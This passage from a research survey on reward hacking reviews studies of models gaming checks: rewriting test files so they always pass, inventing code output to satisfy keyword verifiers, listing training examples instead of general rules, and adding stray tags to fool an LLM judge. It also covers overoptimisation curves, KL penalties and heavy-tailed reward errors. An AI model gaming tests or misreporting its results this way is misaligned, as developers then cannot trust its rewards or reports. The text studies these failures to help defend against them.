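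The pattern also appeared with other training methods. Under GRPO with eight sampled answers per problem, hack share fell by 0.103 for unshared strings and rose by 0.663 for the string common to all problems. Under plain gradient ascent, the common string completely replaced the correct answers, so true accuracy fell to zero while the verifier accepted nearly every answer.

### Controls that separate the prompts

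To test whether shared parameters cause the effect, Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, all starting from the same weights. The hack share then rose by only 0.0019 for each doubling of the number of problems with the same wrong string, compared with 0.0210 for a single network under the same conditions. A simpler policy with a separate table of probabilities for each problem gave a similar result.

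The separate copies did not match ideal inheritance either. When all problems had the same wrong string, the copies' hack share fell by 0.090 and their accuracy reached 0.959. Training can change the odds between equally rewarded answers even on a single prompt, as in the earlier table example with two passing outputs. Sharing parameters adds an effect that depends on the other prompts.

Another control separated the effect of the checker's errors from that of the model's prior tendencies. In the main runs, the demonstrations had taught the model to give a wrong string mostly on problems where the checker would accept it. When a quarter of the problems accepted the same wrong string, 68% of the model's total probability on that string fell on those problems. The control used starting models trained to give one wrong string about equally often on every problem, and varied only which problems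 accepted it. Training now suppressed the string even when half of the problems accepted it. Whether training suppresses a wrong string therefore depends on where the model tends to give it, as well as on how many problems accept it.

A further experiment varied the number of wrong strings per problem and the amount of sharing, each by a factor of eight. Sharing accounted for 43% of the variation in how the odds of a hack changed, and the false-positive rate for 12%.

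### Which errors to fix, and what the KL penalty does

These results suggest that developers who repair a verifier should look for mistakes that the model repeats across many prompts. Li and colleagues compared two repairs, using reference models trained with one wrong string common to all 64 problems and another specific to each problem. One repair made the verifier reject the common string, and the other made it reject all the problem-specific strings. Each repair stopped the verifier from accepting 64 wrong problem-answer pairs, so the two would look equal in an audit that counts errors.

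At the selected learning rate, removing the common string gave an accuracy of 0.987 and removing the particular strings gave 0.909, a gap of 8 percentage points. At three times that learning rate, the gap was 38 points. The verifier's reward was at least 0.973 in all these cases, so it would not have alerted a developer.

Shared parameters explain only part of the smaller gap. The policies with separate tables already had a 6-point gap, because the reference model did not produce the two kinds of error equally often. If the effects are additive, sharing accounts for about 2 points of the smaller gap (the interval includes zero) and about 32 points of the larger one. The practical advice therefore depends mainly on the runs with larger steps.

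A strong KL penalty brought training back to inheritance but lowered accuracy considerably. When each problem had a different wrong string, training without a penalty lowered the hack share by 0.104. With β = 0.3, the hack share did not change, and accuracy fell from 0.978 to 0.821. Inheritance explains most of this loss, since even a perfect filter is correct only 87% of the time if about 13% of accepted answers are wrong. The remaining 5 points or so probably come from answers that still fail at this β.

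The penalty thus preserves the reference model's mix of right and wrong accepted answers, whether or not training would have improved it. This helps when training would amplify a hack, but here it prevented training from removing one.

This is a small workshop study. Its outputs are two digits long, so a shared error has to be one identical string, whereas a language model can make the same kind of mistake in many different words. The researchers planted the errors through demonstrations rather than letting the model discover them, and they measured accuracy on the training problems. Their theory covers only one of the ways prompts affect each other. It predicted the direction of the total effect from other prompts in 93% of averaged cases but only 70% of individual ones, and the influences it leaves out were about as large as the one it describes.

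### Test suites with real gaps

The best evidence of inheritance in language models comes from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), which used errors already present in a public test suite. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small coding model, on 250 short Python problems from MBPP. The reward came from either the original tests, about three per problem, or a larger set of about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Zhang ran each version five times, for 400 GRPO steps per run, with no KL penalty, and fixed the main analyses in advance.

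A program counted as a false positive if it passed the original tests but failed the generated ones. Such programs made up 14.5% of rewarded outputs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change consistent with no growth. In two other small models, the share stayed flat in one and declined in the other. Runs of 800 steps on these two models also showed no growth, although only one of them had enough statistical power for a convincing negative result.

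The models also produced these wrong programs before training. For 11 recurring errors, Zhang drew new samples from the untrained models and kept those that passed only the original tests. In 9 of the 11 cases, the characteristic wrong result appeared in these samples at least as often as in the trained models' false positives. Zhang also estimated each problem's false-positive share from 16 samples drawn before training. These estimates predicted the shares during training with a rank correlation of 0.80.

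Training could have amplified these errors. In about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so the update favoured only programs that were wrong by this definition. The weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but did little measurable harm on new problems. Models trained on the generated tests solved 0.20 percentage points more of these problems, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74.

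The result supports inheritance only weakly. The models improved by less than 3 points on new MBPP problems, so training probably changed them little, and a small change would leave most hack shares nearly the same under any theory. The false-positive count also includes correct programs that the generated tests wrongly reject. Zhang audited all 2,821 false positives from the main model and confirmed that about 48% were incorrect programs.

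### Errors that limit or destroy accuracy

Other studies planted errors that follow a simple rule, and some of these did far more damage. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums of decimal numbers. They altered an otherwise perfect verifier in several ways, trained with *DAPO*, and tested the results on 500 new sums. The models got these percentages right on the first attempt:

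| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |

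The intermediate scores alone don't show amplification. Suppose a reference model is right 20% of the time and gives a wrong answer that the checker accepts 10% of the time. A filter that kept exactly the accepted outputs would be right only 67% of the time. Once nearly all outputs pass, the rewards also contain little information that could improve the model. But no filter that accepts every correct answer could reduce accuracy from 20.6% to 0.6%, so inheritance can't explain the "python" result.

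The two keywords had different effects because they appeared alongside different behaviour. Models that learned to write "Certainly" put it before otherwise ordinary reasoning, while those that learned to write "python" produced code and then invented its output. Egashira and colleagues measured how a phrase was associated with correctness by averaging the true advantage (an output's correctness relative to the other answers in its group) over outputs containing that phrase. They then trained a separate model for each of about 60 three-word phrases, using a verifier that accepted any output containing the phrase.

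Rewarding common phrases associated with wrong answers led to collapse. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the original outputs, and rewarding it led the model to repeat its instructions instead of answering. Final accuracy was about 2%. "Let me verify" had a similar association with wrong answers but appeared in only 5.9% of outputs. The phrase faded during training, and accuracy reached 89%. Phrases associated with correct answers usually spread and left accuracy at an intermediate level.

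A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer accepted fewer wrong answers than one that accepted them on both sides, but the models trained with it ended up less accurate. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided errors pushed the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

When the verifier accepted wrong outputs containing "python" only 80% of the time, training no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the models stopped exploiting the word. This agrees with the earlier analysis of random rewards, because the hack is now less likely to pass than a correct answer. Using a perfect verifier on one step in ten mostly repaired the intermediate outcomes, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on one step in two. A 32-billion-parameter model showed the same kinds of outcome in shorter runs.

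### Hacks that work on every problem

In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a model has to write an expression that combines given numbers to reach a target. It can edit both the solution file and the test file, so it can pass by solving the problem, changing the target, or rewriting the test so that it always succeeds. The researchers can check the arithmetic separately to determine whether the model solved the original problem.

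Two of eight instruction-tuned models learned to hack when trained with reinforcement learning alone. In later runs, models were first fine-tuned on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. These were all the solutions that had passed the tests, and 1.2% of them were hacks. The fine-tuned models almost never hacked at first, but several learned to do so within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually hacked 96% of problems when it always chose the most likely next token, and 85% with random sampling. Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked at all, even after the same fine-tuning.

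In a test with 2,000 examples, raising the share of hacks in the fine-tuning data from 5% to 10% or 20% made three smaller models start hacking sooner, and two of them also ended with higher hacking rates. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same environment with 10% hacking demonstrations, and training on the test reward again quickly produced hacking.

Some of this growth could be ordinary filtering. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and hacks it once in a hundred, hacks already make up 91% of its passing outputs. But Khalifa and colleagues found that some models produced fewer correct solutions as hacking spread, which the ideal policy would not do. Their results are good evidence of amplification, at least in models that already had some tendency to hack.

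*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied a hack that doesn't involve changing files. The model sees descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and has to write a general rule for which ones go east. A rule such as "trains with a red car go east" is a proper answer, but a list of the eastbound trains by name also passes a verifier that checks only the given examples. Renaming the trains exposes the hack, because the list then fails while the general rule still works.

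They found such lists in the outputs of GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, which had gone through reinforcement learning with verifiers. They found none from GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or Ministral, which they classify as trained without it. That comparison is suggestive at best, because the models differ in many other ways. In a more informative controlled experiment, they trained one copy of a model with the weak verifier and another with a verifier that renamed the trains. A gap between the two rewards appeared midway through training with the weak verifier and kept growing, but stayed near zero with the stronger one.

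This shows that the weak verifier caused the shortcuts, but not that training amplified them beyond what the model inherited. The benchmark's ten easier levels had 40 shortcuts, and its ten harder levels had 458. Filtering would also produce more lists on harder problems, where a model seldom finds the general rule. To distinguish amplification from filtering, researchers would need the proportion of lists among passing answers to each problem before and after training.

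### What could explain the different results

Li and colleagues suggest that these studies differ in how many problems each error works on. In Zhang's experiment, each test suite has its own gaps, so a wrong program usually earns a reward on only one problem. In *Countdown-Code*, rewriting the test works on every problem, so each success encourages the model to do it on all of them. This explanation fits the direction of both results, but nobody has estimated u for either experiment.

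The multiplication experiment also only partly matches Zhang's results. Training usually suppressed errors that the checker accepted on only one problem, whereas Zhang found that such errors persisted. This is possibly because a two-digit string can occur as an answer to any multiplication problem, so the checker can reject it on other problems, which makes it less likely. A faulty program for sorting a list is unlikely to appear as an answer to a question about dates, so there may be few such rejections. The modest amount of training in Zhang's experiment could also explain the difference.

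The number of problems an error works on does not fully explain whether it spreads. Every keyword that Egashira and colleagues tested worked on all problems, but some spread while others faded. How often the model already makes the error also matters. When they trained a version of Qwen that never wrote "python", the results resembled those from a perfect verifier. Similarly, most models in *Countdown-Code* did not hack until they had seen demonstrations. The studies also differ in model size, training length and step size, any of which could affect the outcome.

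A direct test would use one language model and one set of problems, keep the number of accepted errors fixed, and vary how many problems share each error. It would track the hack share on each problem at several values of β and measure whether the gradients for the same error on different problems point in similar directions. Li and colleagues propose starting with the training outputs that Zhang released.

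Such a test needs information from outside training, because a correct output and an accepted wrong one get the same reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even the complete training record gives no advantage in detecting accepted errors, and can leave the model's true accuracy undetermined. It proposes auditing some outputs for correctness and using those labels to correct the updates. It reports that this reduced hacking and raised accuracy in simple one-step decision problems.

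## How true value changes as training moves away from the reference model

To see when a proxy reward stops tracking true quality, researchers need a second measure of quality that isn't used in training. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) reports an early measurement of this kind, based on human judgments. The researchers trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They fitted a reward model to labellers' choices, then trained a series of policies against it with different KL penalty weights. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with those written by the original posters.

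Policies that had moved slightly away from the reference model wrote better summaries than it did. As policies moved further, labellers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually they judged summaries with higher reward to be worse. One policy in the series was 250 nats from the reference model. Over 48 tokens, that averages more than 5 nats per token, so the tokens it chose were typically well over a hundred times as likely as under the reference model.

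The same happened with ROUGE, an older automatic score that measures overlap with a human-written summary. ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained without human feedback, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from models trained with human feedback.

### A reward model in place of the judges

Human comparisons cost too much to trace such a curve in detail. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score they defined as the true value. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised against a proxy and checked the gold score along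 the way, at almost no cost.

This design measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not the gap between the gold model and what people want. Gao and colleagues warn that two reward models may share errors that a person would notice. The curves may therefore make overoptimisation look milder than it is.

### Best-of-n sampling

Gao and colleagues optimised against the proxy using both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the developer draws n outputs from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The model doesn't change, but the kept outputs follow a new distribution, whose KL divergence from π0 has a simple formula.

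For each output, let u be the share of the reference model's outputs that score lower. For an ordinary draw, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the winner of n draws, its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 draws must all score lower. The log-ratio is then log n + (n − 1) · log u, and log u averages −1/n for the winner. So

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 0.6 nats for n = 4, 3.6 for n = 100, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000.

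Gao and colleagues treat the formula as exact, but theorists later proved that it is in general only an upper bound. We can picture each output as an interval of ranks whose width is the output's probability. The formula gives the exact KL divergence between the distributions of the winner's rank and an ordinary draw's rank. Going from ranks to outputs merges the ranks in each interval, which can never increase the divergence.

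The difference between the formula and the actual divergence is usually small for long texts, because each text has a tiny probability, but it can be large with a pass/fail reward. If a tenth of the reference model's outputs pass and the developer breaks ties at random, best-of-1,000 sampling produces practically the same distribution as filtering for outputs that pass. The divergence is then about ln 10, or 2.3 nats, while the formula gives 5.9.

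### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose the proxy score is the true value plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with mean zero. The average true value of outputs that score c is then

E[ V | score = c ] = c · Var(V) / ( Var(V) + Var(error) )

If true value and error have equal variance, on average half of a high score is error. With standard deviations of 1, the highest-scoring of 100 outputs has an average score of about 3.5 and an average true value of about 1.8. This gap appears even when no output exploits the proxy, because picking the highest score favours outputs with lucky errors. The top scorer in a large exam tends to do worse on a resit for the same reason.

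Scoring the highest-scoring sample again would help correct for noise that varies each time, but a reward model usually makes the same error on the same sample, so the sample would get the same inflated score.

Under these assumptions, the true value still rises whenever the score rises, but more slowly. Gao and colleagues saw it fall, so they concluded that there was also another cause. They mainly suspect that the proxy is less accurate on unusual outputs. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. Independent errors can also make the true value fall if very large errors are common enough.

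### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues plot the average gold score G against d, the square root of the KL divergence. Without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates, so d is close to a measure of training time. They found that these formulas fitted well:

Best-of-n sampling: G(d) = d · (a − b · d)

Reinforcement learning: G(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b (α and β in the paper) differ between the two methods and between proxies. Gold scores are scaled so that the reference model's average is 0 and one unit is one standard deviation of gold scores.

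Setting the slope to zero shows where each curve peaks. For best-of-n sampling, the peak is at d = a/(2b), with a height of a²/(4b), and the whole gain has disappeared at four times the peak's KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), with a height of b times that distance, and the gain disappears at e² times the peak's KL divergence, or about 7.4 times. The paper shows the fitted constants only in plots, so the table uses invented ones of a plausible shape:

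| KL from π0 (nats) | Best-of-n, a = 0.8, b = 0.16 | Reinforcement learning, a = 0.5, b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| 6.25 | 1.00 (peak, n ≈ 1,400) | 0.79 |
| 9 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.38 (n above a billion) | 0.90 (peak) |
| 100 | out of reach | 0.39 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They arrived at the formula for reinforcement learning more by trial and error, and it can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

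The curves are smooth only because they average over many prompts. For one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy picked these answers:

| n | Answer picked | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
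| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold model prefers the pothole to the sponge, which is the riddle's usual answer, so it is clearly a proxy as well.

### Larger reward models and more data

Larger proxies gave higher peaks in true value, and those peaks came further from the reference model. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same a for every proxy size, and only b fell as the proxy grew. Small changes in b can move the peak a lot because the formula for the peak has b inside an exponential. In the invented example, lowering b from 0.2 to 0.18 moves the peak from 20 to 35 nats and raises its height from 0.90 to 1.07.

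More data also helped, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not raise the gold score, while training on 8,000 different comparisons raised it substantially.

A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a better position than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. Only two sizes were tested, so this is weak evidence about much larger models.

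Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, re-examined the effect of the amount of proxy training data, using newer models. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then ran best-of-n sampling on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 outputs each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score reached as n increased.

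The height of the peak grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this form explained 99.2% of the variation between ten training sizes, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Tests could distinguish √(log M) from log M for the two larger proxies, but not for the smallest. Returns to data clearly diminish steeply, but the exact formula is less certain.

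Aouad and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model in which true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For any quantity f, a standard inequality says that its average under the policy is at most the KL divergence plus log E[exp(f)], where the expectation is over the reference model's outputs. Taking f to be t times the gain in reward over the reference average, for any positive number t, gives

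gain ≤ K/t + t · σ²/2

where K is the KL divergence. The best choice of t makes the right-hand side σ√(2K), which is where the square root comes from. The data set a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, and the best of N normal values is only about σ√(2 log N) above average. The gain can therefore not exceed

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the share of all possible outputs that suit a given prompt. Under this bound, ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats of drift. Going from 2pM = 1,000 to a million raises the ceiling by about 41%.

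The bound explains why true value levels off better than it explains why true value falls. Aouad and colleagues' ideal proxy scores each output at its expected reward given the comparisons. The score therefore never overstates the reward on average, however hard the developer optimises, but a trained proxy's score might.

They also got the same shape when they repeated the measurement with tilted distributions, which they built by reweighting the 8,192 sampled outputs for each prompt. This reweighting keeps the tilted distribution within ln 8,192, or 9.0 nats, of the original pool. They did not train a policy or use human preferences, so this is a good replication for best-of-n sampling but only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

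### A penalty compared with stopping early

The gold score peaks partway through training, so a developer could stop there. Gao and colleagues tested whether an explicit KL penalty works better than stopping early. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with several penalty weights and compared the runs at equal KL divergence.

At a given divergence from π0, the penalised runs had higher proxy scores but no higher gold scores. The theory would suggest the higher proxy scores, because the tilted distribution has the highest expected proxy reward of any policy at its distance from π0. The penalty made the policy settle closer to π0, where its gold score was the same as that of an unpenalised run at that distance. Gao and colleagues liken this to early stopping, and they set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments.

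They also caution that the result may depend on training settings. The algorithm they used, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), already limits how far each update can move the model from a recent snapshot, and they don't know why this seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty.

Newer results suggest that the finding does not hold everywhere. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained Qwen 2.5 models to follow instructions, using a reward model fitted to preferences from GPT-4.1 nano. The same model judged how often the outputs beat a set of reference answers. Every run stopped early, based on the win rate in training:

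| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The KL penalty is ahead by 4 to 9 points, whereas the second and third rows should be about equal if a penalty only stopped training early. The comparison is imperfect because Ackermann and colleagues tuned the penalty weight for each model size and did not compare the runs at equal KL divergence. They also made only one update per batch, so their unpenalised runs were not restrained in the way PPO restrained Gao's. An explicit penalty may matter more when nothing else limits the updates.

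They also trained on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, with two kinds of reward. One came from a rule that checks the answer and its format, and the other from a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that knew the correct answer and gave a score from 1 to 5. These are the shares of test problems solved after training:

| Method | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
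| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the rule-based reward, the KL penalty lowered the small model's score by 8 points and made little difference to the larger model's. With the judge's reward, the penalty prevented a collapse in the larger model. In unpenalised runs, the policy learned to add extra brackets and invented HTML tags, which caused the judge to make errors. The judge results are less informative about early stopping. In the plotted unpenalised run, true accuracy peaked early and then fell, so stopping at the right moment would have preserved some of that accuracy.

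A developer can stop when true value peaks only by measuring it during training. Once the weight of a KL penalty is set, the developer can train without measuring true value, but choosing a good weight requires measuring it.

### Avoiding sharp peaks in the proxy

Gradient regularisation, the best method in both tables, doesn't limit the distance from the reference model at all. Ackermann and colleagues argue that hacks tend to sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a slight change in the output changes the score a lot. A stray tag that turns a judge's 1 into a 5 is an example. The gradient of the expected reward is usually large on the way up such a peak, so they subtract a penalty on its size:

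maximise J − γ · ‖∇J‖²

Here J is the average proxy reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the model's weights, and γ sets the strength of the second term. To estimate that term's effect, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the weights a tiny step along it and computes the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients shows how quickly the gradient is changing. In one set of experiments, this raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly mattered because generating the outputs took 7.4 seconds.

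In an LLM-judged run without regularisation, the gradient grew just as the hacking began, which fits the argument. The proof is less convincing for text because it assumes that outputs vary continuously and that similar outputs have similar true value, whereas changing one digit can ruin a solution. Ackermann and colleagues also admit that the method could favour a region where the proxy is flat but wrong, though they know of no such proxy. The test-rewriting hack in *Countdown-Code* may be one, because many versions of the hack earn the full reward on every problem.

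The same researchers studied reference resets, which keep the KL penalty but periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. In the ideal case, each round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of exp(r/β), so i rounds have the same optimum as one round with a KL weight of β/i. In practice, resets did better than any fixed weight they tried. On Reddit summaries judged by a gold model, a 1-billion-parameter policy beat the human-written summary 78% of the time with resets and 62% with an ordinary penalty. The researchers attribute the improvement to the later part of each round, when the reward has levelled off and the policy moves towards flatter regions.

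### Containing a faulty proxy or repairing it

A KL penalty does not correct the proxy's mistakes. If the reference model is equally likely to give two answers and the proxy scores the worse one higher, then by the ratio formula for the tilted distribution, no penalty weight makes the better answer more likely than the worse one. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) start from this observation in *GARDO* and conclude that only outputs with misleading scores need a penalty.

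He and colleagues train image generators. When they rewarded images for how well a program could read the text in them, ordinary training produced legible signs in noisy, blurred pictures. A KL penalty on every image can prevent this, but it slows learning on images whose scores are accurate. They instead rank each image in a batch by the proxy and by two other reward models. If an image beats 95% of the batch on legibility but only 30% and 40% on the other two, its uncertainty is 0.95 minus the average of 0.30 and 0.40, which is 0.60. Only the most uncertain images, about 10% of the batch, receive the penalty. They report that this is enough to prevent reward hacking. The method also updates the reference model periodically and rewards variety. It can detect an error in the proxy only if the other reward models don't share it.

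Wang and colleagues object that KL control only restricts optimisation of the same proxy, so they change the reward instead. They assume that the true rewards differ from the proxy's by at most a fixed total. They look for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning the gap between its reward and that of the best policy for the same true rewards. In the version they use, the worst case raises the reward of a single output that scores well but that the policy rarely produces. Their algorithm therefore adds a bonus for such outputs, which stops the policy from concentrating entirely on the output with the highest proxy reward.

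In the benchmark, this method reached a peak gold score of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. A more familiar cautious rule, which maximises the worst-case reward itself, reached 0.79. Each score is the highest point on its curve, so the differences don't come from stopping some runs too late.

The most direct fix is to collect new labels on the policy's current outputs and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate from their fitted curve that covering the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold score by b · d · log k. With the invented constants, four stages would raise the score at 100 nats from 0.4 to 3.2. The estimate assumes that the constants stay the same and that distances add across stages, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

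### The same distance with different results

Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning follow different curves, so KL divergence alone does not determine true value. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence for the same improvement. The two methods looked more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in true value. Changes unrelated to quality, such as a different choice of synonyms, can also add many nats of KL divergence, while a large change in behaviour can add only a few.

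Suppose half of the reference model's outputs are helpful and half are harmful. One policy produces only the helpful outputs and another only the harmful ones, each keeping their relative probabilities unchanged. Both policies are ln 2 (about 0.69) nats from the reference model.

The divergence gives a range for the average true value. The inequality behind the σ√(2K) bound limits both increases and decreases, so if V is normally distributed under π0 with standard deviation σ, a policy at 2 nats has an average true value between 2σ below the reference model's and 2σ above it. If rare outputs are much worse than a normal distribution allows, the average can fall further.

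## How the size of rare reward errors decides what the KL penalty protects

Two proxies can be equally accurate on ordinary outputs and still give very different results under the same KL penalty, because one of them occasionally makes enormous errors. To study this, write the proxy reward of an output as

U = V + X

where V is the true value and X is the fixed error. Fresh noise can be left out, since only the mean score affects the optimum.

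### Normal errors

In the simplest case, V and X are independent under the reference model, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The factor exp(U/β) equals exp(V/β) · exp(X/β), so the tilted distribution shifts V and X separately. Each mean rises by 1/β, which adds 1/(2β²) nats to the KL divergence from the reference model.

With a budget of 8 nats, β is about 0.35 and both means rise by 2.83. The proxy reward rises by 5.66, so half the apparent gain is real. A perfect proxy would have raised V by 4 with the same budget.

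When the error X is normally distributed, a larger spread means that more of the KL budget goes to increasing X instead of the true value V. If X has a standard deviation of 3, the proxy reward rises by 12.6 and V by only 1.26. But V still grows with the square root of the budget, so a larger budget always increases true value.

### Heavy and light tails

This changes if very large errors are common enough. X has a heavy tail if, for every positive number c,

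e^(ct) · P(X > t) → ∞ as t → ∞

An error distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Power laws and the lognormal distribution have heavy tails, while the normal and exponential distributions have light tails.

A policy that produces only outputs with X above t, in the reference model's proportions, has a KL divergence of ln(1/P(X > t)). These are the costs in nats for three distributions:

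| Minimum error t | Normal | Exponential, P(X > t) = e^(−t) | Power law, P(X > t) = t^(−3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53 | 10 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 5,006 | 100 | 13.8 |
| 10,000 | 50 million | 10,000 | 27.6 |

Under the power law, an error a hundred times as large always costs the same additional 13.8 nats.

### Large rewards at almost no divergence

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Theorem 1) that if a quantity has a heavy tail under the reference distribution, another distribution can give it an arbitrarily high mean with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference.

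The proof uses a distribution in which the probability of exceeding a high threshold t is raised to c/t, while the relative probabilities of values on the same side of t stay the same. Values above t average more than t, so this adds at least about c to the mean. The KL divergence from the original distribution is roughly (c/t) · ln(1/P(X > t)). With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

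The power law in the table starts at X = 1 and gives errors above 10,000 a probability of one in a trillion under the reference model. Raising this probability to 0.001 adds about 0.001 × ln(10⁹) − 0.001, or 0.02 nats, to the KL divergence. Errors above 10,000 average 15,000, so the mean reward rises by about 15. If V is independent of X, the true value of these outputs is no better than average, so mean V hardly changes.

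For comparison, a normally distributed error with the same standard deviation, 0.87, could add at most 0.17 to the mean reward for 0.02 nats. More extreme errors make the bargain even better:

| Threshold | New chance of exceeding it | KL divergence (nats) | Added mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.020 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.034 | 1,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 15 |

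By Theorem 2, a bounded KL divergence keeps the mean of a light-tailed quantity bounded, and that mean returns to the reference level as the divergence goes to zero. The inequality behind the σ√(2K) bound gives the same result.

Theorem 3 extends Theorem 1 to language models. The reward depends only on the finished text, so for any distribution over texts that the proof needs, there is a rule for choosing tokens that produces it.

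Together, the theorems imply that if V has a light tail and the errors give U a heavy one, there are policies whose proxy reward goes to infinity while their divergence goes to zero and their true value approaches the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The theorems do not require V and X to be independent.

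### Whether training finds such policies

These theorems show that the policies exist, but not that training will find them. No policy is optimal when the reward is heavy-tailed, because the sum Z in the tilted distribution is infinite for every β, so the objective has no maximum.

A real model can write only finitely many texts up to its length limit, so its rewards have a maximum and an optimum exists. Kwa and colleagues therefore treat a reward as heavy-tailed in practice if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range.

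With a fixed β, they expect proxy reward and divergence to grow together, which might allow V to grow as well. V would grow in the independent model, because the factor exp(V/β) has the same effect on V whatever the distribution of X. They are more worried about a cap on the divergence, or a β that the software keeps adjusting to hit a target divergence. A cap leaves a fixed number of nats to divide between better answers and more frequent hacks. If a hack earns thousands of points, using nats for better answers adds much less reward, so V probably ends up near its starting level.

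Training is also very unlikely to sample an output with a probability of one in a trillion. If it did, the score would stand out in the training logs. However, someone reading a few hundred outputs from the final policy could easily miss a hack that occurs once in a thousand outputs. The danger is greater when the policy can reach extreme errors gradually, with each step earning more reward than the last.

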